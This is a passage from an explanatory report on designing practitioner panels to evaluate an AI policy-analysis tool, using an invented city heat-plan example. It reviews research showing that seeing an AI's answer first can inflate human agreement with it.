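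People affected by the same rule also differ among themselves. In *DOCKET*, the benchmark built on public comments about proposed US regulations, commenters agreed with other commenters on the same regulation 75% of the time, but with labor commenters only 67% of the time. The size of that gap is uncertain because the benchmark uses LLMs to judge whether two comments agree, and other LLMs often didn't confirm the disagreements the main one found. Still, a panel of care-home owners would probably rate an answer about the heat plan's staffing rules differently from a panel of care workers.

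### One answer, three reasonable ratings

Suppose that one of the twenty judgement questions is "Can the city keep its cooling centres open through a long heatwave?" and the tool gives this invented answer:

> Probably not, because the plan relies on library staff and volunteers to run the centres and names nobody to relieve them after the third day.

The drafter of that chapter marks "disagree" because she thinks the tool missed an agreement she negotiated for the neighbouring county to lend staff from the fourth day. The plan mentions the agreement in an annex as "mutual aid".

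The manager of one of the centres marks "agree". Last July he had to close on the fifth day, because the county was dealing with the same heatwave and sent nobody.

A researcher who has studied heat plans in several cities marks "unsure" because "mutual aid" could mean staff for the centres or only extra ambulances. She also knows of cities that kept their centres open without naming relief staff in the plan.

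All three have read the answer carefully and are being reasonable. The drafter compares it with what the city arranged, the manager with what happened, and the researcher with what the text supports. Splitting the answer into claims would separate the dispute about the annex from the one about the forecast, but the three would probably still disagree about the forecast. The agreement rate for this answer is one in three, but it might have been 100% with three centre managers or 0% with three drafters.

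*Evaluative Misalignment in LLM-Supported Policy Analysis* (Yang and Zhu, 2026), a short paper for the Americas Conference on Information Systems (AMCIS), describes divergence among evaluators in the authors' own work. It discusses two cases, one in which an LLM coded qualitative material and another in which it summarised policies. The paper distinguishes mismatches between human reasoning and the model's behaviour from mismatches among evaluators, and argues that evaluation should be "role-aligned". Its account is preliminary and doesn't measure how often evaluators diverge.

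One way to apply the idea to the heat plan is to ask people only about what their role equips them to judge. The drafter could say whether the tool read the annex correctly, and the manager could say whether the forecast is realistic. But fewer people would then rate each point, and the person who knows most about a point often has a stake in it.

### Knowledge and conflicts of interest

Drafters and managers know the facts, but many of the answers are about their own work. A drafter may reject a fair criticism of her chapter. A manager who has spent years asking for more staff may accept any claim that the plan is underfunded. These conflicts of interest bias the agreement rate in opposite directions, so the city can't correct the 72% by assuming that insiders are too harsh or too generous.

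Insiders may also rate the policy instead of the answer. A nurse who thinks the centres should open at 28°C may mark "disagree" on an answer that correctly gives the threshold as 32°C. A practice item could prevent much of this by showing an accurate answer about an unpopular rule, with a note that "agree" is the right mark.

Research on structured expert elicitation has dealt with similar problems for longer. Elicitation methods are used to obtain numerical estimates from experts when data are scarce, for example on how many patients are likely to recover under a given treatment. Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues (2026), in *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA*, advise researchers planning trials for rare diseases to prioritize impartial experts who have no part in the trial. *Critical Orientation in the Jungle of Currently Available Methods*, which covers ways of tracing food poisoning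 to its sources, describes a steering group that prepares the questions and whose members don't serve as experts.

The second rule is easy to apply here: whoever wrote the 30 questions or bought the tool shouldn't rate the answers. Applying the first rule strictly would exclude everyone who drafted or runs the heat plan, and we would lose the knowledge that made practitioners worth asking. But the impartial experts in a medical elicitation still treat the disease. Their nearest equivalents here are people who do the same jobs in other cities. They know how cooling centres work and have no reason to defend this plan.

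Outsiders like these can criticise the plan more freely, but they have to rely on its text for local facts, so they would not know about the drafter's staffing agreement. They can also have interests of their own, for example if a consultant hopes to work for the city.

Former insiders are a possible compromise. In *The End of the Policy Analyst?*, Safaei and Longo asked two panels of retired senior public servants to judge briefing notes written by people, by early language software, or by software with human editing. They told only one panel about the software. Retired officials know what a briefing note has to do, and their careers no longer depend on praising anyone's policy. But their knowledge of a particular plan goes out of date with each revision.

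If insiders do serve, the city can check for defensiveness by separating the tool's answers that praise the plan from those that criticise it. If drafters accept nearly all the praise and little of the criticism, while other evaluators accept both at similar rates, the drafters may be defending their work, or they may know of measures that the tool missed. Their comments can help the city distinguish between these explanations. A comment such as "See the annex on mutual aid" is more useful than "this is unfair" because the city can check it.

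### Three published panels

Three recent projects recruited panels of very different sizes, and the largest provides the least evidence about the AI's output.

Yang, Kim and Yoon (*PASTA*, 2026) tested a tool that compares descriptions of AI systems with laws such as the EU AI Act. Kozachek and Srivastava (*Read and Ignore*, 2026) studied what LLM agents do when given vague instructions and the files of a fictional public service, such as a hospital planning its ward cover. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, 2026) built a tool at Harvard that scores AI policies by how closely they relate to five goals, including national security and civil rights.

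| | PASTA | Read and Ignore | Harvard instrument |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 3 licensed attorneys | 7 practitioners with doctorates | 24 experts in AI policy |
| Source | Upwork, a freelancing platform | The alumni network of the authors' university | The authors' personal networks, and referrals from interviewees |
| Task | Score 324 pairs of texts that the tool also scored | Label about 50 agent runs each in the main round | Discuss the goals and scoring criteria |
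| Time | 8.7 hours on average | Not reported | About 30 minutes |
| Pay | $50 an hour | Voluntary | Not reported |

The PASTA study has an independent-answer design. Lawyers compared one section of a system's description with one article of a law, and scored from 0 to 5 how relevant the section was to the article and how far it violated the article. The tool's violation score was within one point of the lawyers' median for 94% of these pairs, and its relevance score for 87%. The lawyers were outside specialists with 6 to 10 years of legal practice and experience of assessing AI documentation. They could judge what a description implied under the law, but couldn't know whether it was true of the system.

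Yang and colleagues also chose the sections that the tool itself had given the highest violation scores, so the lawyers had little chance to find violations in sections the tool had wrongly passed.

None of the seven practitioners in *Read and Ignore* had helped write the study or build its scenarios, so they had no files of their own to defend. Because the researchers had invented the records, none of the practitioners could know from experience that a budget figure, for example, was out of date. All seven had written dissertations on applied AI in one of the study's four fields, which makes them a more uniform group than the word "practitioners" suggests. Only one specialised in healthcare and only one in environmental monitoring, so any run from those fields that two people rated had at least one rater from another field.

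The Harvard panel was broader. Six of the 24 experts worked or had recently worked in government, eleven were in universities or think tanks, four were in companies and three were entrepreneurs. But they reviewed the rubrics (the lists of criteria behind the scores), not the scores the tool gave to particular laws. They also found the weights of the criteria too abstract to criticise as numbers. Their interviews can support the choice of criteria, but readers could easily mistake the involvement of 24 experts for evidence that the scores are accurate.

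These experts warned that a policy's effects depend on funding, enforcement and years of implementation as well as on its text, which limits any test based on a document. One suggested adding enforcement to every rubric. A panel that has only read the heat plan can't tell the city much about its funding, enforcement or implementation.

### How many people should rate each answer

One evaluator per answer is too few, because the result may depend on that person's taste. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026) reports on a challenge in which AI systems answered questions about the EU AI Act. Of the ten questions the systems failed most often, two concerned Annex III, the law's list of high-risk uses of AI. The answers to these two weren't decisive enough for the annotator, though another lawyer might have welcomed the caution. The paper acknowledges that these failures may partly reflect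 the annotator's preference.

Most guidance on elicitation recommends five to ten people. Bojke, Soares and colleagues (2021), in *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making*, reviewed 16 sets of guidelines and found that this range was one of the few points on which the guidelines agreed. *Recommended methods for the collection of clinical expert judgment in rare diseases* cites a study in which panels of three to sixteen usually performed best, with six as the optimum. *Structured expert elicitation for long-term survival outcomes in health technology assessment* found that published studies used a median of six experts.

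The heat plan's five evaluators are at the lower end of that range. However, Bojke and colleagues found little empirical evidence for most choices in elicitation, and the guidance is about estimating quantities. If six doctors estimate a recovery rate, their errors may partly cancel out. For judgement questions, the mix of roles matters at least as much as the number of people. The drafter and the manager of the cooling centre disagree because they have different information, and adding ten more drafters would only move the agreement rate towards the drafters' view.

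The city also has to choose between rating more answers and getting more ratings per answer. With 150 ratings, it could have 30 answers rated five times, 50 rated three times or 150 rated once. Rating more answers better shows how the tool handles different questions, while getting more ratings per answer shows how much the result depends on the rater. Kozachek and Srivastava compromised by giving 230 runs to one rater and 60 to two. The overlap was enough to show that raters often disagreed about how substantial an agent's written work was, which is one reason the researchers checked that work against the records instead.

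Two evaluators would probably be enough for each text question in the heat-plan test, since a third could settle any disagreement by checking the document. That would save 30 ratings, enough for all five evaluators to rate six more judgement answers.

### The case for a small panel of insiders

If only twelve people have drafted the heat plan or run services under it, five evaluators are a large share of the people who know it well. Fifty strangers might all miss that "mutual aid" refers to a staffing agreement. If those twelve would also use the tool, their opinion of its answers is directly relevant to whether the city should adopt it. A small panel is also easy enough to repeat when the tool changes.

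One argument against choosing all five evaluators from the same twelve colleagues is that they have sat in the same meetings and may share the same mistaken beliefs. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among five people who learned about the policy separately. Each evaluator contributes a fifth of the ratings. Anonymity is also hard to protect, because a manager may recognise who wrote a comment about the volunteer rota.

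How much these weaknesses matter depends on what the city wants to decide. Five insiders are a reasonable panel for deciding whether the heat team should try the tool on its own plan, but a poor basis for a vendor's claim to other cities that practitioners agree with 72% of the tool's answers. Replacing two of the five with people who run cooling centres elsewhere would take little effort and reveal some of the assumptions the local staff share.

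### Recruitment and dropouts

Researchers often recruit people they already know, as the Harvard team and Kozachek and Srivastava did. *Understanding current UK practice for the incidental identification of vertebral fragility fractures*, an elicitation study about spinal fractures on CT scans, recruited its eight experts through the research team's existing links and public websites. Seven of the eight were also involved in academic research. Recruiting through contacts is fast, and for a specialised subject it may be the only practical way.

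Recruiting evaluators through contacts is riskier when the contacts belong to the company that made the tool. Its acquaintances may want the product to succeed, and people who disliked an early demonstration are unlikely to be on its list. Volunteers can also be unrepresentative. Jiang and colleagues warn that experts eager to take part may have stronger opinions for or against the treatment than other experts do.

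The most distinguished practitioners may not be the most accurate evaluators. Jiang and colleagues cite research in which years of experience and publication records were poor predictors of accuracy. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, a case study in natural resource management, adds that relying on such credentials, or on self-ratings and peer recommendations, can produce uniform groups and exclude knowledgeable people. These findings come from estimates that researchers could later check against the truth, which isn't possible for most judgements about a policy. They are still a good reason not to give a senior drafter's "disagree" more weight than a centre manager's "agree".

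A fairer method is to list everyone who qualifies in each role and choose names at random, as one team planning a rare-disease trial did. With only twelve eligible people, the city may have to invite all of them. It should then ask those who decline why, because some reasons, such as thinking these tools are a waste of money, are probably related to the answers, while others, such as being on leave, are not.

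Evaluators who leave partway through can change the result as much as people who never join. Suppose the most critical of the five heat-plan evaluators agreed with all ten text answers but only five of the twenty judgement answers. If she had dropped out and the city had discarded her ratings, overall agreement would have risen from 72% to 78% (93 of 120), and agreement on the judgement questions from 60% to 69% (55 of 80), with no change in the tool's answers.

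The size of a panel can also become ambiguous when experts drop out. In one appraisal of a medical treatment, covered by the review of survival studies, the organisers recruited six experts. All six joined the discussions, but technical problems prevented one from giving individual judgements, so the panel could be reported as having either five or six experts.

### Time, payment and discussion

The PASTA lawyers' total fees would have been about $1,300, and they spent an average of about 97 seconds on each pair. At that pace, a heat-plan evaluator would need nearly 50 minutes for 30 answers, plus time to reread the plan. The practitioners in the robotics study had 20 minutes for all their responses. Tight time limits encourage evaluators to choose whichever mark takes the least thought, and encourage insiders to rate from memory. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty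 Analysis*, which explains methods used by the European Food Safety Authority, recommends giving experts the relevant evidence in a convenient form and enough time to review it beforehand.

Paying evaluators by the hour is better than paying them per answer, which rewards speed. For city employees, the equivalent is time to do the evaluation during working hours. Without it, the panel will overrepresent people with light workloads or strong feelings about AI. The fee should never depend on the result, and someone other than the vendor should pay it if possible.

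Five evaluators who talk to each other before rating no longer provide five separate opinions, because the others may defer to the most senior person or to whoever speaks first. However, *Critical Orientation in the Jungle of Currently Available Methods* notes that without direct exchanges, nobody can check whether the experts understood the questions.

The IDEA protocol ("Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate") addresses both problems. Experts answer alone, discuss their answers together, and then answer alone again before an analyst combines the results. In the heat-plan test, the drafter would learn from the discussion that the county sent nobody last July, and the researcher would learn what "mutual aid" covers. Both might change their ratings to "agree". Or the drafter might explain that the city has since signed a firmer agreement, and the manager might change his rating instead.

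The city should keep both sets of ratings and calculate its main agreement rate from those given before the discussion. The later ratings show which disagreements came from missing facts and which remained when everyone had the same information. If everyone moves towards the head of department's ratings and nobody mentions a new fact, they are probably deferring to the head.

### What to publish about the panel

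Readers need to know who the evaluators were, how the organisers found them and what stake they had in the policy or the tool. Even established fields often omit this. The survival review found no declarations of the experts' conflicts of interest in any of the studies it drew from the wider literature. It also examined appraisals for Britain's medicines-assessment body. Only two of these recorded that the organisers had collected declarations, and the public documents didn't include them.

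*Read and Ignore* is a better model. Kozachek and Srivastava report the recruitment route, qualifications, fields and workload of their raters, and how many runs two people rated. They also say that two of the 350 planned ratings were left empty and that they logged the edit history of each rating sheet. A statement for the heat-plan test could be as short as this invented one:

The audit office, which had no part in buying the tool, invited all twelve people who have drafted the heat plan or run services under it. Four declined, three for lack of time and one without giving a reason. Eight began, and two drafters and three service managers rated all 30 answers. Of the other three, two stopped because of their workload and one because she objected to the tool. The evaluators worked alone, during paid hours, and took between 40 and 95 minutes. Both drafters had written chapters that the questions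 cover.

The city should also say whether the 72% includes the partial ratings from the three evaluators who stopped. But it should be careful about publishing separate agreement rates for each role, because colleagues could work out how two drafters had rated their own chapters. Someone outside the evaluators' line of management can hold the individual ratings, check them for signs of defensiveness and report only whether there were any.

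## What seeing the AI's answer first does to a judgement

Even if the five heat-plan evaluators never speak to each other, they all read the tool's answer before rating it. Their 108 "agree" marks include some from people who would have said much the same thing unprompted and some from people who agree only because they have seen the answer, and the form doesn't distinguish between them.

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described anchoring in 1974. In their best-known demonstration, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. Those who saw the wheel stop at 65 gave higher estimates than those who saw it stop at 10, although the number had nothing to do with the question. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the number they have seen and don't adjust far enough.

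An AI's answer is relevant to the question, so it makes sense to take some notice of it. Researchers who study advice measure how much notice people take with the "weight of advice", which Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) explain in *Stuck on Suggestions*:

*w* = (*F* − *I*) / (*A* − *I*)

*I* is a person's initial estimate, *A* is the advice and *F* is the final estimate. If a centre manager expects 200 visitors on a hot day, reads that the tool predicts 300, and changes her estimate to 230, the weight is 0.3. Rosbach and colleagues report that, on average, people move about 30% of the way towards advice, and that moving halfway is generally reasonable when the advice is independent and well meant.

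The heat-plan form can't record a partial move like the manager's. Someone who moves 30% of the way towards the tool's opinion may still mark "disagree", or may mark "agree" and look like someone who held that opinion all along.

### Four routes to an "agree"

Seeing the AI's answer first can make practitioners more likely to agree with it in at least four ways. One example is the tool's answer that the plan does too little for people who live alone, because the plan's phone calls reach only those on the register.

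The answer narrows what the evaluator considers. After reading about the register, she mostly thinks about whether it is adequate, when she might otherwise have thought about home visits, neighbours and the cost of running a fan.

The AI's reasons can also persuade a practitioner, whether or not they are good. *AI Consilium*, a 2026 paper on medical second opinions, cites a randomised study in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't remove the harm. According to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations can increase over-reliance on AI, but they reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. Reasons are therefore riskier on judgement questions, where there is little to check.

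Agreeing is also easier than checking, because a practitioner can mark "agree" in a second but may have to reread a chapter to justify marking "disagree". In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people evaluate LLM answers over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface features such as fluency, and accepted wrong answers that were well written.

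Finally, the answer can remind the evaluator of something true. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), people labelled what a speaker's words revealed about the speaker, and an LLM found some clues the labellers had overlooked. One was the Italian for "This doesn't look vegetarian!", which suggests the speaker is vegetarian. An evaluator who had forgotten that people must join the register would be right to change her mind after reading the tool's answer.

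An AI's answer improves a practitioner's rating when it reminds them of a fact, and may improve it when it persuades them with a good argument. If the answer narrows their attention or leads them to skip checks, the rating only looks better informed than it is. Practitioners may also mark "agree" more often because of acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says.

### Four policy experts

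The most relevant experiment involved professional policy analysts. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) asked four experts in international policy to analyse interviews about AI policy in India. The interviewees came from government, companies and civil society, and each interview lasted about an hour. The experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 from early 2024.

The experts first drew up lists of the topics in one set of interviews. Two worked unaided and found 14 and 21 topics, which they merged into a list of 27. The other two received GPT-4's list of 22 topics and transcripts it had already labelled. They found 14 and 12 topics and merged them into a list of 12. They mostly grouped or deleted GPT-4's topics and rarely added their own.

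All four then agreed on a final list of 20 topics. GPT-4's list did not include five of these in any form: civil society advocacy, transportation, policy institutions, policing and surveillance, and academia. Most of the five took up little of the interviews, but the experts firmly defended including policing and surveillance. With only two people in each group, some of the difference between 27 topics and 12 may reflect who they were. Still, we would expect such a difference if a ready-made list narrows what people look for.

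In the second stage, the experts marked which of the 20 topics applied to each paragraph of four new interviews. Each expert labelled one interview unaided and another with GPT-4's labels on the screen, which they were told to check and correct. Choi and colleagues measured agreement between the experts' labels and GPT-4's using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 0 when two sets of labels match no more often than chance and 1 when they are identical.

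| Expert | Kappa with GPT-4, unaided | Kappa with GPT-4, suggestions shown | Words per minute, unaided | Words per minute, suggestions shown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 110 | 130 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.71 | 92 | 215 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 87 | 330 |
| 4 | 0.29 | 0.84 | Left out (interrupted) | Left out (interrupted) |
| Mean | 0.44 | 0.715 | 96 | 225 |

GPT-4's precision, the share of its labels that the expert also chose, rose from 44.0% when the experts worked unaided to 71.4% when they saw its labels. Recall, the share of the expert's labels that GPT-4 had also chosen, rose from 57.7% to 79.5%. The same model would have looked much better in an evaluation based on the assisted labels.

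The experts varied widely around this average. Kappa rose by 0.55 for the fourth expert but by only 0.02 for the third, who worked almost four times as fast with suggestions. The first expert sped up by only 18% but moved noticeably towards GPT-4. Among these few people, then, speed was a poor guide to how far someone had followed the model. The rows also compare different interviews, some of which were probably easier to agree on. But for every interview, the assisted reading was closer to GPT-4's than the unaided reading was. Without the interrupted expert, mean kappa still rises from 0.49 to 0.67.

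Choi and colleagues report a *p*-value of about 10⁻¹⁴ for the difference, but this greatly overstates the strength of the evidence. Their test treats each paragraph as a separate observation, although the paragraphs came in groups of about 44, each from one person reading one interview. Four people all moving in the same direction is good evidence that the effect exists, but not of its size among practitioners in general.

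GPT-4's suggestions did change what the experts chose, and Choi and colleagues conclude that the suggestions anchored them. But the experiment also can't show whether the assisted labels were worse, because the only standard of correctness was the experts' own unaided work, which may have contained oversights that GPT-4's labels helped to fix.

### Larger samples and a warning

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested the effect on far more people in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*. They collected over 7,000 annotations from 410 crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online. The main texts were 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccines. Five people read each excerpt and chose from 20 labels, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. These majority labels overlapped with GPT-4's by 40% when people worked unaided, and by 81–87% when they saw GPT-4's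 suggestions, depending on how the screen presented them.

Schroeder and colleagues then treated the majority labels as the right answers and scored GPT-4 against them. They used F1, which combines precision and recall in a score from 0 to 1. GPT-4 averaged 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the labels from people who had seen its suggestions. For one label, "health education and support", the score rose from 0.20 to 0.76. GPT-4's labels were the same in both comparisons, so the scores rose only because the human labels differed.

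GPT-4's suggested labels would also have changed what a researcher concluded about New Yorkers. Majorities who worked without the labels found 4 excerpts in which people based their vaccine decisions on data, while majorities who saw them found 19.

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain why people's answers ended up close to GPT-4's. People who saw suggestions failed the study's comprehension checks about as often as those who didn't. They also spent longer on each excerpt, 66–79 seconds with GPT-4's suggestions compared with 54 without, although an extra question about the suggestions may account for the extra time.

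When the screen had already highlighted GPT-4's labels, the overlap between those labels and the ones all five annotators chose rose from 8% to 38%. For the same reason, unanimity among the heat-plan evaluators would be weaker evidence than it seems. However, crowdworkers may be easier to influence than specialists, a question Schroeder and colleagues leave to later research.

A natural response is to warn people, and *Costs and Benefits of AI-Enabled Topic Modeling in P-20 Research* (Akter, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) tested this with six analysts and a set of school improvement plans written by principals in Missouri. The paper shares two authors with the study of Indian AI policy. The analysts labelled some plans unaided, some with an LLM's suggestions, and some with suggestions plus an explicit instruction to be sceptical because of anchoring.

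| | Unaided | Suggestions | Suggestions and warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement with the AI | 54.6% | 73.4% | 71.4% |
| Agreement between analysts (kappa) | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Words per minute | 74 | 71 | 90 |

The warning removed only 2 of the 19 percentage points. The analysts always worked in the order shown in the table, so practice may explain why they were fastest at the end and perhaps some of the change in agreement.

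Another analysis in the same study compared how often analysts found each of 13 topics, such as attendance or professional development. The frequencies were similar in all conditions, with no significant differences. Both results can be true, because analysts can find attendance in the same number of passages but choose more of the passages that the AI chose. The study was small and could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points in how often analysts found a topic. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that anchoring always changes a document analysis as much as it changes individual labels.

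### Which errors people catch

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) studied what makes people correct an AI. They showed 2,784 online participants tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, and asked whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written these suggestions themselves, including the errors. The experiment can compare the conditions under which people accept suggestions, but it can't show how much the suggestions changed their judgements, because every participant saw them.

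The effects were weaker than the literature on bias might suggest. Participants who had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected one rejected fewer figures, both wrong and correct, so their accuracy hardly changed (68% with the extra work and 66% without). Whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong made no clear difference to later decisions, and neither did a bonus for the most accurate participants.

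Attitudes to AI mattered more. Sceptics caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. A city that recruits evaluators from colleagues who volunteered for an AI project may therefore get a higher agreement rate than one that invites everyone.

The kind of error had the most effect on whether participants caught it. They caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, and about 77% of those where the figure came from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required them to apply the rules for what counts as a valid figure, although the rules were on the screen. In the heat-plan test, an evaluator would probably notice if the tool wrote "21 cooling centres" instead of "12", but would be less likely to notice if it had counted libraries that don't meet the plan's definition of a centre.

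These mixed results fit the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which concludes that automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs, appears to vary in strength with task, interface and accountability.

### Experts and newer models

Practitioners' knowledge of their subject may only partly protect them from being misled by an AI's answer. The best evidence on this comes from medicine, where researchers can often establish the right answer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% of the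 time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the shares were 82% and 46%.

Rosbach and colleagues found a much smaller effect. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimates. The AI improved the experts' performance on average, but it led them to replace a correct estimate with a wrong one about 7% of the time. More experienced experts relied on it less, and all relied on it more when short of time.

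The two studies differ in how often the advice was wrong and in whether the researchers had first built up trust in it. The heat-plan test may build up trust, as the radiology experiment did, if evaluators start with ten text questions that the tool answers correctly and then move on to the judgement questions. Beck and colleagues found no such effect after three good suggestions, but three may be too few.

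Other trials with language models give conflicting results. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised study in which physicians followed an LLM's diagnostic advice even when it was wrong. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for signs of copying in real consultations and found none. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who didn't. But this is a coarse test, because a classifier could miss a few changed diagnoses among many ordinary notes. The doctors also had a patient in front of them, which gave them information that the chatbot couldn't override.

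None of these experiments used policy documents, and the 2026 work most relevant to the heat-plan form tested members of the public. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose questions that the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. Participants could decline to answer any question.

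In the last of the five experiments, the AI's advice appeared automatically, as it does in an endorsement design. People declined to answer 35% of the time without advice and 1% of the time with it. When they earned money for right answers and lost it for wrong ones, the figures were 39% and 7%. In an earlier experiment, access to advice raised average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%.

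The heat-plan evaluators chose "unsure" in 24 of 150 ratings. If seeing an answer discourages practitioners from admitting uncertainty even a fraction as much as it did with film trivia, some of the 108 "agree" ratings should have been "unsure". The comparison is limited because film trivia gives people little to reason from, while practitioners can draw on their own knowledge.

These studies only partly cover how newer models change the problem. Marcoccia and colleagues also tried their questions on GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which all failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others. As models improve, unaided practitioners should agree with them more often, which leaves less room for anchoring. But noticing the remaining errors is likely to take specialist knowledge, as with the rule-based errors that Beck and colleagues' participants mostly missed.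 Evaluators may also be less alert to an error after reading 25 good answers in a row.

### When deferring is right

Someone could object that a rise in agreement isn't necessarily a bias, because an evaluator should defer to a tool that has analysed the plan more thoroughly than she has. *From Tool to Teammate* describes a trial in which clinicians diagnosed cases with either a customised GPT model or conventional resources. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 9.9 percentage points higher than those with conventional resources, and those who gave their own opinion first scored 6.8 points higher. The difference between the two AI groups was not significant. Seeing the AI's opinion first evidently didn't prevent clinicians from benefiting from it.

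*Evaluating PDPL Compliance in E-Commerce Websites* helps to show how often people reading documents would have been right to defer to an AI. Two researchers read 91 privacy policies from websites operating in Saudi Arabia and answered four questions about each, such as whether customers could have their data deleted. OpenAI's GPT-5 then answered the same questions. The answers matched in 298 of 364 cases (82%), and the researchers examined the other 66 to find out why they differed.

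| Reason for the mismatch | Cases |
| --- | --- |
| The researchers had made a mistake | 4 |
| GPT-5 had made a mistake | 2 |
| GPT-5 read the policy or question more strictly | 40 |
| GPT-5 read the policy or question more generously | 20 |

One of the four human errors involved a website that let customers have their details removed if they disagreed with changes to its privacy policy. The researchers overlooked the condition and recorded a general right to deletion. In another, they missed a statement about how long the company kept data because it was in an introductory paragraph. An evaluator who had seen GPT-5's answers would have been right to follow them in both cases.

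Most of the mismatches, 60 in all, came from differences in interpretation. In 31 of them, GPT-5 did not count a right to a copy of one's data because the policy lacked the question's phrase "in a readable and clear format". The researchers had knowingly accepted policies without those words. Someone shown either answer, with its reason, could reasonably have agreed. In an endorsement design, practitioners would probably have agreed with GPT-5 in many of these 60 cases simply because its answer was the one they were shown.

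The researchers classified disagreements that they were part of, so they may have underestimated their own errors. The study also asked only whether a policy declared something. The heat plan's judgement questions leave much more room for interpretation, so correcting plain mistakes probably accounts for an even smaller share of any rise in agreement there.

Deferring to the tool helps only if the tool is right, which is what the evaluators are supposed to find out. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals in which correct AI support made accurate decisions much more likely, while incorrect support made them less likely than having no support. It is sensible for a doctor to trust a reliable system if doing so usually helps, but an evaluator who trusts the tool in the same way can't provide independent evidence that it is reliable.

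### How much of the 72% could be assent

A simple model shows how much this matters. Let A_blind be the share of ratings in which the evaluator would have reached the tool's answer without seeing it. Let *s* be the share of the remaining ratings that become "agree" once the evaluator has seen the answer. The agreement rate in an endorsement design is then:

A_seen = A_blind + *s*(1 − A_blind)

Suppose the heat-plan evaluators would have agreed with the tool 55% of the time without seeing its answer. If seeing the answer first turns 38% of the would-be disagreements into agreements, the measured agreement rate is 0.55 + 0.38 × 0.45, or about 72%. Of the 150 ratings, about 82 would reflect independent agreement, and about 26 of the other 68 would have changed to "agree".

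The same 72% also fits many other combinations. Rearranging the formula gives A_blind = (A_seen − *s*) / (1 − *s*), which can be applied to each kind of question.

| Would-be dissenters who assent (*s*) | Independent agreement, all questions | Text questions | Judgement questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 72% | 96% | 60% |
| 20% | 65% | 95% | 50% |
| 38% | 55% | 94% | 35% |
| 50% | 44% | 92% | 20% |

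Seeing the AI's answer first hardly affects the 96% agreement on text questions, because so few ratings could have changed. The 60% agreement on judgement questions could reflect independent agreement anywhere from 60% down to 20% or less. The real gap between the two kinds of question is probably wider than any single row shows, since evaluators can check text answers against the plan and should be less willing to agree with wrong ones.

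Seeing the AI's answer first also makes good and bad tools look more alike. If 38% of the practitioners who would have disagreed on their own agree after seeing the answer, whichever tool they are rating, a ten-point difference in independent agreement between two tools shrinks to about six points.

The experiments with and without suggestions give a rough idea of plausible values for *s*.

| Study and measure | Unaided | Suggestions shown | Implied *s* |
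| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choi and colleagues, GPT-4's labels that experts also chose | 44.0% | 71.4% | 49% |
| Akter and colleagues, agreement with the AI | 54.6% | 73.4% | 41% |
| Akter and colleagues, agreement after a warning | 54.6% | 71.4% | 37% |
| Schroeder and colleagues, overlap of majority labels with GPT-4's | 40% | 81–87% | 68–78% |

By this measure, 38% is a moderate assumption. But these people were choosing labels from a list rather than judging a written answer, and none of them was rating an analysis of their own policy. The majority rule in Schroeder and colleagues' study also exaggerates *s* compared with individual ratings, because swaying one or two people can change the result.

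Because *s* covers all four routes, it isn't a rate of error. It includes both evaluators whom the tool reminds of a forgotten page and evaluators who don't bother to check. The model also counts "unsure" as dissent, although someone who is unsure is probably easier to persuade than someone who firmly disagrees.

The formula also ignores people whom the answer pushes away from the AI's view. Rosbach and colleagues note that the weight of advice can be negative, meaning that someone moves in the opposite direction from the advice, for example because they think it is biased. A drafter might privately believe that her chapter neglects people who live alone, yet mark "disagree" when a machine points it out. If a share *r* of those who would have agreed independently turn against the answer, the model becomes:

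A_seen = A_blind + *s*(1 − A_blind) − *r* A_blind

If independent agreement is 55% and *r* is 10%, *s* would have to be 50% instead of 38% to produce the same 72% agreement. The two effects partly cancel, so an agreement rate close to the independent one doesn't prove that evaluators ignored the tool's answers. The city can't estimate *s* or *r* from its 150 ratings, because it never asked anyone the questions without showing them those answers.

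## Test designs that separate independent judgement from assent

To learn how much of its agreement rate is assent, the city has to change what evaluators see or when they see it. Some designs add a few minutes to the form, while others need a bigger panel or a little deception.

### Answering before seeing the tool's answer

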